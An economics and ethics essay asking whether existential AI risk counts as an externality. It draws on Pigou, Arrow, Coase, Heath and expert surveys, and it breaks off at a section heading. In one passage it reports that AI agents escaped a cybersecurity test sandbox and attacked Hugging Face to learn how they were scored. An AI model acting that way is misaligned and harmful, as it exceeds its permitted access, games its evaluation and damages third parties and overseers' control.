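# Is Catastrophic and Existential AI Risk an Externality?

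## Efficient markets, market failures and the risk in question

In economics, an externality is an effect of one party's activity on others that the party's costs and prices do not reflect. Pollution is the textbook case. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed the smoke of factory towns in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and the idea he developed there still underlies much of the case for taxing carbon and limiting emissions. More recently, people have applied the word to advanced artificial intelligence. On this view, AI companies collect the revenue from increasingly capable systems, while everyone else bears part of the risk that those systems will kill a great many people, or all of them. Economics can help determine whether the word fits, but what would follow for the companies is partly an ethical question.

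### The smoke and the laundry

Suppose a factory makes nails, and the household next door dries its washing outdoors. A crate of nails sells for £10. The last crate of the day costs the factory £8 in iron, coal and wages, so the owner makes it for a £2 profit. Smoke from making that crate also soils the neighbour's sheets, and washing them again costs her £5. The £8 is the private cost of the crate, the part paid by whoever decides to make it. The social cost, which includes the costs to everybody, is £13. The factory has used up £13 worth of other things to make something worth £10, but the owner pays only £8 and so has no financial reason to stop.

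Making the last crate is wasteful because the owner and the neighbour could both gain from a deal not to make it. Suppose the neighbour paid the owner £3 to leave it unmade. The owner would have £1 more than the sale would have brought him, and the neighbour would have £2 more than if she had washed the sheets twice. The buyer would lose nothing, because the crate was worth to him exactly the £10 he was about to pay. Economists call a state Pareto efficient, after Vilfredo Pareto, when no change could make anybody better off without making somebody worse off. The outcome in which the last crate is made is therefore not Pareto efficient.

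An efficient factory may still pollute. Crates from the factory's best machine cost only £3 to make. The £5 of washing brings their social cost to £8, which is still less than the £10 a buyer will pay, so an efficient factory keeps making those crates and emitting smoke. Efficiency also doesn't settle who should pay whom. It can be efficient for the neighbour to pay the owner to cut the smoke, or for the owner to compensate the neighbour. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be efficient too. Pareto efficiency means the absence of waste, and anyone who also wants fairness has to argue for it on other grounds.

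Part of the case for competitive markets rests on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under this theorem, a competitive market equilibrium is Pareto efficient if certain conditions hold. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each gave it a modern proof in 1951.

- There is a market for everything people care about. That includes goods at later dates and goods that depend on how events turn out, so that a person can buy today a payment that falls due only if her house burns down.
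- Everybody takes prices as given, because no buyer or seller is large enough to move them.
- Buyers and sellers share the same information about what changes hands.
- There are no unpriced effects. What one party does reaches the others only through prices.

The proof relies on the mild assumption that people always want a little more of something. Suppose a planner proposes a reallocation that makes Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new bundle of goods must cost more at market prices than her present one, or she would already have bought it. By similar reasoning, nobody else's new bundle costs less than their present one. Together, then, the new bundles are worth more at market prices than the goods people now have. But firms have already chosen the most profitable production plans at those prices, so the economy cannot produce goods worth that much, and the proposal is impossible.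 The first step of the proof fails for smoke, because the neighbour would gladly have bought clean air, and could have afforded it, but nobody was selling it.

A market failure is a breach of any of these conditions. A monopolist who holds back supply to keep the price up breaches price-taking, and a dealer who sells a car without disclosing that its gearbox is about to fail breaches shared information. The conditions overlap. For example, smoke's effect on the laundry is unpriced because there is no market in clean air. The first condition requires a complete set of markets, including a market in every risk, however remote or large, and many risks have no such market.

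### Heath's market failures approach

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, built a theory of business ethics on this piece of economics. He set it out in "A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics" (2004), later included in his essay collection *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014).

Heath begins by noting that competition permits conduct people would resent almost anywhere else. A baker who opens across the street from another baker and takes half his customers has deliberately done him real damage, yet owes him no apology. Heath compares the market with sport and the courtroom, where the rules set the parties against each other and release them from some ordinary duties of consideration because the contest produces something worth having. In the market, the contest produces prices at which supply meets demand and resources go where people value them most.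 Heath claims that this result entitles firms to pursue profit, even though no firm aims at it.

If profit-seeking is justified because it promotes efficiency, it is not justified when the profit comes from inefficiency, as it does in a market failure. Heath concludes that a firm may not pursue such profits, for example by shifting costs onto its neighbours or hiding a defect, even where the law allows it. Much of commercial law exists to prevent these profits, through pollution limits, competition law and disclosure rules. But legislation is slow and imprecise, enforcement costs money, and regulators often know less than the firms they regulate. Where the law leaves a gap, Heath expects managers to forgo these profits voluntarily.

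He turns the idea into a list of rules for firms:

- minimize negative externalities;
- compete only through price and quality;
- reduce the gap in information between the firm and its customers;
- do not exploit the fact that ownership of a company is spread over many shareholders;
- do not put up barriers that keep new competitors out;
- do not use the profits of one line of business to drive rivals out of another;
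- do not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections;
- do not seek tariffs or other protection;
- treat price levels as given;
- do not behave opportunistically towards customers or other firms.

Most of these rules restate the theorem's conditions as instructions. The rule about regulation goes further and requires more than compliance. A factory that pays lobbyists for ten years to prevent a smoke limit has broken Heath's rule, even if it then obeys the limit fully.

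The Chicago economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits within the rules of the game. He ruled out deception and fraud, but he also said that an executive should not spend more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires. On Heath's account, there is no good reason to forbid deceiving customers while allowing pollution that harms neighbours, because both breach the conditions under which markets are efficient. Stakeholder theorists hold that managers owe duties to employees, suppliers and communities much as they do to shareholders. Heath rejected that view too, in "Business Ethics Without Stakeholders" (2006). He holds that managers should still work for the shareholders, and that limits on how they may do so protect everyone else.

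This makes his approach a comparatively lenient test. Under it, profit is a respectable aim, and firms need not be charitable or balance interests. A firm that failed even this test would be hard to defend on market grounds.

The rules rest on the idea that a firm should act as though its market were perfectly competitive, even though it knows the market is not. Under the resulting as-if test, a firm may use a strategy only if that strategy would still be open to it in a perfectly competitive market with every cost priced. The owner of the nail factory can apply the test to each crate. If the factory had to pay for the washing, it would lose £3 on the last crate, so he should not make it. It would still earn £2 on a crate from the best machine, so he may make that one.

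Here the word "minimize" in Heath's first rule needs some care. It cannot mean "reduce to nothing" if the ideal market is the guide, since the ideal market has smoke in it. There is also a loose end about money. In the ideal market the owner would pay £5 for the smoke of every crate he makes, including the ones worth making. If he produces only the efficient number but pays nobody, his neighbour still washes her sheets twice at her own expense, and £5 of his profit on each crate still comes from the market failure. The as-if test tells him how many crates to make. Whether he must also hand over the £5 is less clear from the test alone, and for a harm worse than dirty sheets the answer matters a good deal. (Critics have broader doubts about taking guidance from a market that has never existed.)

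### Two kinds of AI risk

Some harms from AI look just like the smoke that dirties a neighbour's laundry. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them, according to the Czech press report SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hugging Face is a single identifiable victim that is still in business and can add up its losses and claim compensation.

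The risks that prompt talk of extinction are far more severe, and people often confuse two kinds of them. A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or social collapse from which humanity could recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe took generations to recover. An AI catastrophe might be a pandemic from a pathogen designed with an AI system's help, or a long breakdown of power and food supply. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

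An existential outcome differs from a catastrophic one in that humanity cannot recover from it, rather than strictly in the number of dead. If people permanently lost control of their future to AI systems, that would be existential even if few of them died. Survivors of a catastrophe would still have courts and treasuries of some kind that could compensate victims and change the rules, which would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be left.

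Outside this distinction, usage is loose, so estimates from different studies are hard to compare. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 how likely various AI risks were to have catastrophic outcomes within five years, with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of "catastrophic". With business as usual, they put the chance above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks on their list. This result is less startling given that Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much higher threshold, an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years, compared with about 0.01 percent for a million deaths.

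### What AI researchers think the odds are

The largest regular survey on the gravest outcomes comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The results of its newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, among them the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake.

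The main question was about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. AI Impacts pooled the answers of 1,489 people to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

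The question covers existential outcomes in general, including those that people survive, so the 10 percent figure is not the median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction. A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely but permanent loss of control quite possible could still answer 10 percent.

In an earlier round of its survey, in 2023, AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers and asked several differently framed questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who got the general question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

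The sample behind the newest figure leaves out nine in ten of those invited, and if worried researchers answer such surveys more readily than unworried ones, the median is too high. Critics had already complained that the 2023 round leaned towards alarm, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on, and their staff are not obviously less worried. In a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. However, Palisade found its twelve speakers through its own contacts, and members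 of safety teams are over-represented among them, as SMARTmania notes.

Wording is probably the larger worry. Portfolio reports that researchers in the same survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date moved to 2098. Nobody has a good explanation for a 56-year gap between such similar questions, and researchers whose dates shift that far with the phrasing may not have firm probabilities of extinction either. Answers also depend on who is asked. People who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a close variant of the 2023 question, and their median fell between 40 and 60 percent.

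Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-response question. This is compatible with a 10 percent estimate, since a person can take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about disinformation day to day.

The forecasts of mass death, as distinct from extinction, depend heavily on how fast AI advances. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median forecast was 2 percent if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 percent if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. In the second scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15 percent. The experts disagreed about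 whether smaller disasters would provoke protective rules before one of that size could happen.

Even the low figure, a 2 percent chance of killing a tenth of the world's eight billion people, implies 16 million expected deaths. None of these estimates rests on observed frequencies, because there are none, and a reader could reasonably divide them by ten. The low figure would then imply 1.6 million expected deaths, still a large harm by the standards of any other industry, and companies continue to develop these systems.

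The smoke harmed a neighbour, and that harm had a price of £5. The risk of ending humanity falls on everyone, including the owners of the AI companies. Is it an externality in the same sense? If it is, can a market in which every cost has a price still determine what a firm may do?

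## Does AI risk meet the economic definitions of an externality?

Economists have never settled on one definition of an externality. Berta's *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (2017) recounts how several theorists tried to define the term in the 1950s and 1960s, each complaining that nobody had yet succeeded. Berta credits Francis Bator with introducing the word in 1957. The purpose of the concept also changed. Pigou wrote about real nuisances such as smoke, but according to Medema (2020), such cases had dropped out of the discussion by the 1950s, and theorists were asking how external effects break the conditions for an optimal allocation in a competitive system. A definition meant to describe smoke and one meant to mark the limits of a theorem may differ on whether an unusual case, such as a chance of extinction, counts as an externality.

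Suppose a laboratory releases a new AI model that raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million for every year it stays in use. The figure is invented and deliberately small. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is about one in a thousand a year, roughly a thousand times as much. With eight billion people alive, the added risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. The laboratory sells the model to businesses at a profit, while the people at risk include a nurse in Accra who has never used it.

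### Pigou's gap between private and social cost

In Pigou's account, A provides a service to B, who pays for it, and incidentally harms other people, with no practical way to make A compensate them. (Dahlman (1979) quotes the passage in *The Problem of Externality* and then attacks it.) Here the laboratory is A, a business customer is B, and the nurse is one of the other people. Chips, electricity and salaries make up the laboratory's private cost. The social cost also includes the extra chance that the nurse and everyone else will die, which the laboratory does not pay for.

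Customers don't accept the risk by buying the product. A customer who cancels her subscription still faces practically the same danger, because the laboratory goes on selling to everybody else. Her payment reflects what the service is worth to her and doesn't account for the risk. The danger to the laboratory's own staff and shareholders narrows Pigou's gap, but would close it only if they bore all of the risk.

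In September 2026 an opinion piece in The National, an Emirati newspaper, applied Pigou's idea to AI and described the limits of the comparison. People could see a factory's smoke, trace it to a chimney and eventually put a cost on the damage. AI developers cannot always explain why a capability has emerged, and when harm follows it may be unclear whether the developer, the company that deployed the model or the user is responsible. These difficulties make the cost harder to measure and collect, but they don't exclude AI from Pigou's definition, which includes difficulty in enforcing compensation.

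### Real effects and price effects

William Baumol and Wallace Oates gave a stricter definition in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975), with two conditions. First, a person's wellbeing or a firm's production depends on real (non-monetary) quantities that others choose without particular attention to the effect on that person or firm. Second, whoever makes the choice does not pay an amount equal to the cost to others or, if the effect is a benefit, receive an amount equal to its value.

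The word "real" rules out a large class of effects. If the laboratory's model translates documents for pennies, a translator may lose half her income because the price of her work has fallen, even though nobody has damaged her tools or her health. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Since Jacob Viner in 1931, they have distinguished it from technological externalities, a term that has nothing to do with computers and covers effects that act on people directly, such as smoke. The translator's clients save what she loses on the work she still does for them, and the lower price moves work to whoever can do it most cheaply. Her loss may be a good reason to help her, but like that of Heath's baker it is not waste. The distinction is less clear outside the ideal market. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price effects can also cause inefficiency when some markets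 are missing, which may matter for a translator who could not insure her income.

The National lists job losses alongside AI-assisted biological threats, which mixes pecuniary and technological externalities. Job losses mostly come about through wages and demand, whereas deaths in an extinction would not come about through any price, and nobody would gain a matching amount from them.

A single release can have both kinds of effect. Suppose it also takes customers from a rival company, which responds by cutting short the safety tests on its next model. The rival's lost sales are a price effect. The extra danger from the half-tested model is a real effect, but Baumol and Oates's definition attributes it to the rival, which chose to cut the tests, and so somewhat understates the first laboratory's responsibility.

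The phrase "without particular attention" is harder to apply to AI, because AI companies do attend to catastrophic risk. They employ safety researchers and test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for independent evaluators and common safety standards, The National reports. Taken literally, the condition would mean that a laboratory that worries about extinction imposes no externality while a careless one does, even if their models are equally dangerous. But Baumol and Oates meant it to exclude deliberate harm, such as a driver swerving to splash mud on a pedestrian he dislikes. The economist Ezra Mishan similarly remarked that a man who slowly poisons his mother-in-law affects her consumption, but nobody would call this a spillover. He defined external effects as unintended by-products of otherwise legitimate activity.

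On that reading, the clause excludes malice. A factory owner may know exactly what his smoke does to the neighbour and still choose his furnace because it is cheap, and the laboratory's choice is similar. A laboratory that gave the nurse's life as much weight as its own profit would already be making the decision an ideal market would lead it to, so calling its remaining risk a market failure would be odd. But a company competing for customers is unlikely to give the nurse's life that much weight.

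If a cult engineered a pathogen with the model's help, the attack would fall outside Mishan's definition because the harm would be intended, as in the poisoning. The laboratory's contribution would still meet the definition, because making such attacks easier would be a by-product of its pursuit of sales. Mishan's word "legitimate" is harder to apply, since some critics think nobody should build such systems at all and would see the laboratory as more like the poisoner.

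The payment condition is easier to establish, because the laboratory pays taxes but no charge that rises with the danger of its models. The laboratory may also provide benefits it cannot charge for. For example, a drug discovered with its help might one day save the nurse. If those benefits saved more than 8,000 lives a year, the release could be good for the world on balance. It would still have a harmful effect that the laboratory doesn't pay for, and a safer version of the model would reduce that effect.

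If an AI laboratory paid in full for the risk it creates, whether that risk was still an externality would depend on the definition. For Mishan, an external effect still exists after someone prices it properly. In the tradition of Kenneth Arrow, as Berta explains, an effect with a price is an ordinary commodity and no longer an externality, even if the effect itself, such as smoke, continues.

### Exposure to a risk, or the harm itself

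AI has not caused human extinction. One could therefore say that the laboratory affects the nurse only if the catastrophe happens, or that exposure to the risk is itself the effect, so she is worse off from the day of the release.

For ordinary hazards, it makes little difference whether the externality is the risk itself or only the resulting harm. If chemical plants kill a hundred people a year, a government can charge every plant for the risk it imposes or charge the plants that explode for the deaths they cause, and the totals will be about the same over decades. The choice matters for extinction, because there is no harm to charge for beforehand and nobody left to collect the charge afterwards. If only the harm counts, an AI laboratory's private and social costs are equal until everyone dies, so extinction would count as an externality only when nobody was left to use the concept.

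Standard theory supports counting the exposure. Economists usually assume that people facing risk care about expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, measures wellbeing this way when he extends the efficiency theorem to an uncertain world with a market for every contingency. A higher chance of death lowers the nurse's expected utility at once. People also behave as though exposure matters when they buy smoke alarms or ask for higher pay in dangerous jobs, even if no fire or accident follows.

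It is less clear whose probabilities to use. They have to come from the best available evidence, which for AI means a wide range of expert guesses. Arrow instead lets each person judge by their own probabilities. On that approach, the nurse has lost nothing if she has never heard of extinction risk from AI or thinks it nonsense. The external cost would be huge in a population as worried as the audience at the Harvard event and close to nil in one that had never considered the question, and the laboratory could reduce it with a reassuring advertising campaign. But people can be in danger without believing it, as a sleeping neighbour is when odourless carbon monoxide seeps through the wall.

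Dread of AI may not count as an externality. Mishan wanted to exclude "psychic" effects, such as a man's sadness at hearing that others have grown richer, and Arrow wondered whether the concept should cover everything a person cares about. But the nurse's extra chance of dying is a separate effect, which exists whether or not anyone dreads AI.

### The formula of Buchanan and Stubblebine

Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, wrote the relationship down:

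Uᴬ = Uᴬ(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ, Y₁)

Uᴬ is the utility, or wellbeing, of a person A. The X's are activities that A controls, such as what she eats and how long she works. Y₁ is an activity that another person, B, controls. An externality is present when A's wellbeing depends on Y₁.

Let A be the nurse and let Y₁ be the amount of use the laboratory allows its model. Write p for her yearly chance of dying in an extinction, which depends on Y₁, and u for the value of the life she has, with death counted as zero. Then

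Uᴬ = (1 − p(Y₁)) × u(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ)

and one more small unit of use changes her utility by −p′(Y₁) × u, where p′ is the risk that the extra unit adds. The change is a loss as long as extra use adds risk and her life is worth living. Nothing among her X's gets her out of it. Berta calls a person in this position an "externality taker", by analogy with the price taker of the perfect market. The neighbour of the nail factory could buy a tumble dryer or move house, and the nurse has no equivalent.

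The formula requires only that B control the activity, and the laboratory decides whether to release the model. The laboratory doesn't have to control everything that happens between the release and the disaster, just as a factory doesn't have to control the wind that carries its smoke. The condition is met even if the model does things that nobody told it to do, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

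Buchanan and Stubblebine call an externality marginal if a small change in the activity would change the affected person's utility. It is infra-marginal if a small change would make no difference to her but the activity as a whole does. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, and ten thousand people download them. If the danger comes from the weights being public at all, one more download adds nothing to a bystander's risk, though she would much prefer that the laboratory had never published them. A regulator who examined only the next download would find no added risk.

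An externality is Pareto-relevant if some change to the activity could make A better off without making B worse off. Suppose six more months of testing would remove the extra risk but cost the laboratory and its customers a total of $2 billion. If each of the eight billion people at risk would pay up to a dollar to remove it, they could cover the $2 billion and still be $6 billion better off, so the externality is Pareto-relevant. If they would pay only ten cents each, they could raise only $800 million, and the externality would be Pareto-irrelevant, although the effect on the nurse would be just as real.

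The smoke from the nail factory's best machine was Pareto-irrelevant in this sense. The economics blog Knowledge Problem gives the example of someone who pays the neighbours for the pleasure of their flower garden. If the neighbours plant no more than before, the payment only moves money from one household to another. Paying a laboratory for tests it would have run anyway would also only move money.

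### A missing market that is also a public bad

In a 1969 paper, largely repeated in the 1970 chapter, Arrow treated an externality as a commodity that has no market. He describes an activity that affects n people as a production process with n joint products, one for each person affected. If each product had its own price, the theorem would hold again. In the laboratory's case there would be eight billion extra commodities, one for each person's added risk. If the nurse had a right to be free of hers, the laboratory would have to buy that right from her before the release.

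No such market exists, and Arrow identifies two obstacles that apply here. A seller must be able to exclude people who don't pay, but the laboratory cannot release a model that endangers everyone except the nurse. There must also be enough buyers and sellers for competition to set a price, but each of these eight billion markets would have only one buyer and one seller, who would have to bargain over the price.

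Arrow noted that not every missing market is an externality. He kept externalities separate from the missing markets for many kinds of risk and for most goods to be delivered in the future. Extinction risk from AI belongs in both groups, since it is an unpriced effect of one party on others and also a risk that people cannot trade. Arrow also describes markets that are missing because the most any buyer would pay is less than the least any seller would take, which is not by itself a sign of waste. Even if no sane person would accept extinction risk at any price, it differs from these cases because people bear the risk from an AI laboratory without agreeing to it, whereas no steel changes hands unless someone agrees to sell it.

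The exclusion problem makes extinction risk a public bad as well as an externality. A pure public good, such as national defence, is equally available to everybody in the community once somebody provides it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter that Buchanan published in 1968, notes that the enjoyment may be "positive or negative", and where it is negative the good is a public bad. Smoke is a rather impure public bad, because it is thicker near its source and people with money can live upwind. Extinction risk is about as pure as a public bad can be, because extinction leaves no survivors and so everyone has the same chance of dying in it.

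Lesser AI catastrophes would affect people less evenly. In a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, a billionaire with a remote island would be more likely to survive than a nurse who was still going to work.

Extinction risk is a public bad. Buyers of bread face the same price and choose their own quantities, whereas everyone faces the same extinction risk and people differ in how much they would pay to reduce it. If a laboratory adds one in a million to that risk, the cost is therefore the sum of what each person would pay to avoid the increase, which is Paul Samuelson's 1954 rule for public goods applied to a bad. Each person also has a reason to let others do the objecting, since she would benefit from a safer world whether or not she had helped to pay for it. Khomyn, writing in 2026 about the stock-market listings of AI companies, calls AI safety a public good and adds that each laboratory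 collects the rewards of moving fast but bears only a fraction of the cost of getting safety wrong.

### Andrew Leigh's five forces

The fullest recent use of the term comes from Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government. He titled the opening section of his May 2026 Giblin Lecture "The last externality", and the Australian Treasury published the text as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

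Leigh argues that the marginal social benefit of effort to reduce extinction risk (M) is greater than its marginal private benefit. This is Pigou's gap applied to a benefit instead of a harm, since the protection helps others more than it helps whoever pays for it. In Leigh's model, extinction risk rises with the stock of dangerous capability (A) and falls with the stock of defences (D). For AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models, while D covers alignment research (work on making systems pursue what people want), testing and monitoring.

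He names five forces that keep M too low. People not yet born cannot pay or vote for their own survival, which he calls an intergenerational externality. Countries free-ride on one another's precautions because the survival of the species is a global public good. Firms and states build A faster than D because capability brings profit or strategic advantage, while the benefits of defence spill over to rivals. Policymakers have little data for estimating the danger and may guess too low. Insurers can price fire because about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but no comparable record exists for extinction. Politicians get little credit for disasters that don't happen.

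Leigh's diagnosis is broader than its heading, because not all of these problems are externalities. People not yet born, other countries and rival firms are third parties, and the decision affects them without compensation. Underestimating the danger and politicians' preference for visible crises are different problems, which could arise even in a world with one government and one AI company. The difference matters for remedies, because a charge on dangerous models would be a tenth of the right size if it were based on a tenth of the true risk.

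### Coase and Dahlman against the concept

Leigh describes too little protection, where Pigou would have described too much harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought that economists were too quick to decide which of two parties was doing the harming. He never uses the word externality there. He objects to asking how to restrain A when A harms B, because restraining A harms A. In his main example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray on to a neighbour's farm. Keeping a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops, but giving it up costs meat, and the farmer could instead leave the strip along the cattle's route unplanted. There would be no damage without both the cattle and the crops, and for Coase the question is which arrangement leaves the most value overall. (If striking deals cost nothing, he argued, the two would reach that arrangement by themselves.)

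Part of this carries over easily to the AI laboratory. Holding the model back costs the owners money and deprives users of whatever they would have done with it, and both losses count. Whether the people at risk could also protect themselves depends on how the danger arises. They have something like a fence against a pandemic started by a malicious user. Leigh lists several such protections, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and some of these might be cheaper than stripping every model of its knowledge of biology. It is hard to say what the equivalent of a fence would be against an AI system that has escaped human control and is more capable than the people trying to stop it.

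Dahlman goes further and asks why an unwanted side effect would ever persist. In his example, the owner of a laundry next to a steel mill could pay for cleaner air, just as the nail factory's neighbour could. If she doesn't, finding the other party, agreeing terms and checking that the mill keeps to them must cost more than the deal is worth. These transaction costs use up resources just as making steel does, so a deal that isn't worth its cost would be a waste, and the smoke that remains is efficient. She might be wrong about the costs and put up with smoke she could profitably have removed. Dahlman replies that she decided correctly on what she knew, and that an observer who calls the result a failure is assuming that somebody knows better.

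Dahlman concludes that the standard proof of market failure depends on an unfair comparison. Economists compare the actual world, where deals are costly, with an imaginary one where they are free, and then recommend government action without showing that a government could do the job more cheaply. In his view, the term "externality" indicates little except "the political beliefs and value judgments" of the person who uses it.

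Eight billion people could not negotiate with a laboratory at any reasonable cost, so on Dahlman's reasoning the laboratory's one-in-a-million risk is efficient until somebody describes an arrangement that would remove it for less than the removal is worth. This demand is fair. People sometimes talk as if calling a risk an externality showed that a tax, a licensing agency or a pause would do more good than harm, and it does not. Evidence can meet the demand, for instance an estimate of what six more months of testing would cost. Dahlman accepts that taxes, standards and prohibitions can be justified where they lead to an outcome that people agree is better.

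His argument also overlooks the simplest arrangement, in which the laboratory decides on its own to run the extra tests. It needs nobody else's agreement, so the costs that stop the nurse from bargaining don't stop the laboratory from acting as though she had. Arrow suggested that accepted norms of behaviour partly compensate for market failures, and Heath's rule about minimizing negative externalities is such a norm. Dahlman draws on the criticism of Arrow by Harold Demsetz, who called such hopes the "people could be different" fallacy. Demsetz may well be right about what competing firms will do, but his point fails as an objection to telling them what they ought to do, since every ethical rule requires somebody to behave differently.

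So the label is useful to a firm, even if it settles little for a government. It separates the nurse's risk, which a firm following Heath must try to reduce, from the translator's lost income, which ordinary competition permits. Here is how the laboratory's one-in-a-million risk is classified under each definition.

| Definition or test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pigou: a paid service does others a harm that nobody can make the provider compensate | Met | The laboratory's costs leave out the risk to the nurse |
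| Baumol and Oates: the effect is real | Met | Death does not work through prices |
| Baumol and Oates: whoever causes the effect does not pay its full cost | Met | The laboratory pays no charge that rises with the danger |
| Buchanan and Stubblebine: marginal externality | Met | More use of the model adds risk, except where the weights are already public and the effect is infra-marginal |
| Arrow: missing market | Met | Nobody can buy or sell exposure to the risk |
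| Baumol and Oates: others choose "without particular attention" to the victim | Met with strain | Laboratories do attend to the risk, though without giving it full weight |
| Mishan: unintended by-product of legitimate activity | Met with strain | Some critics deny that the activity is legitimate |
| Buchanan and Stubblebine: Pareto-relevant externality | Met with strain | The answer depends on what caution costs and what people would give for it |
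| Pecuniary externality | Not met | The harm is not a change in anybody's prices or wages |
| Externality only if the harm occurs | Not met | The test could be passed only after everyone had died |
| Dahlman: a feasible arrangement would do better | Not met by the risk alone | Somebody has to compare the costs of the alternatives |

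## How much of the danger falls on the firms themselves

An extinction would kill an AI company's staff and owners along with everyone else, so some people conclude that the risk is not an externality. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued this in a comment on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI* (2025). A factory can dump its waste on people downstream, he wrote, but the engineers and investors responsible for an extinction would die too, and their billions of dollars in shares would be worthless. He also expects the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, to reach people everywhere. Each company would therefore already take into account "a big slice" of the harms and benefits to society. On this view, companies take roughly the risks the world would want them to take, except when they misjudge how large those risks are.

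### The insiders' share

Suppose 5,000 people work for the laboratory or own enough of it to influence its decisions. If a release killed all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, these insiders would be one in every 1.64 million victims. The laboratory's one-in-a-million chance of a release amounts to roughly 8,200 expected deaths a year, and insiders account for 0.005 of one death, or one death every 200 years.

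Insiders tend to be rich and may pay more than most people to reduce their risk of death. Suppose each would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, while everybody else would pay $1. The insiders' share of the total cost rises, but only to one part in 164,000. If the laboratory paid the whole $2 billion for the six months of testing, the benefit would be worth $8.2 billion to outsiders and $50,000 to insiders. Protecting their own lives would justify the testing only if each insider would pay $400,000 to avoid that one-in-a-million chance.

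The size of the risk matters too. If what people would pay rises in proportion to the danger, an insider would pay $400,000 to avoid a 4 percent chance of dying. A laboratory that saw a 4 percent chance of its model killing everybody would therefore run the tests out of self-interest. The rest of the world would want them at a risk of about one in four million. Barnett is right about the most reckless releases, but between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 164,000, the insiders would skip tests that everybody else wants. (People probably demand more than proportionate payment for large risks, so the true upper figure may be below 4 percent, but that closes little of the gap.)

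Larger expected gains would make insiders less careful. At the same rate, an insider who stood to gain $100,000 from the release would accept a 1 percent chance of dying. If the whole population faced that risk, the expected death toll would be 82 million.

Barnett would reply that outsiders gain as well. They do, but the laboratory's choice would match the world's only if its insiders received the same fraction of the benefits as of the harm. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created for society. That is more than 30,000 times the insiders' share of the harm from an extinction. Even if the 2 percent went to ten million shareholders, who would make up one in 820 of the dead, their share of the benefits would still be 16 times their share of the harm.

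Barnett supports his case with a model by the economist Chad Jones that weighs faster consumption growth against a higher chance of extinction. Barnett points out that nothing in the model lets one party take the benefit while another bears the risk. But in the version he describes, a single planner chooses for everyone, so there is no other party to harm. The model can help determine how much risk is worth taking, but not whether a company would choose that amount.

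Concern for other people could make a bigger difference than fear. An insider who gave each stranger's life a millionth of the weight of her own would value everyone else's lives together as much as 8,200 of her own, and would refuse the $100,000 if the risk were above about one in 820,000. But people's concern doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller describes asking students to imagine hearing that an earthquake has killed more than 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country, and then cutting off the tip of their little finger. The students admit that if their mother asked what was wrong, they would mention the finger.

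AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who could call off the largest model yet built. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one, and stopping would badly damage her career. She values humanity's future highly, but at less than ten times her career, so she goes ahead. She would have to value it at a hundred times her career for stopping to seem worthwhile. The catastrophe might also come decades after she had enjoyed the benefits, which makes her less cautious still.

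### When a rival would deploy anyway

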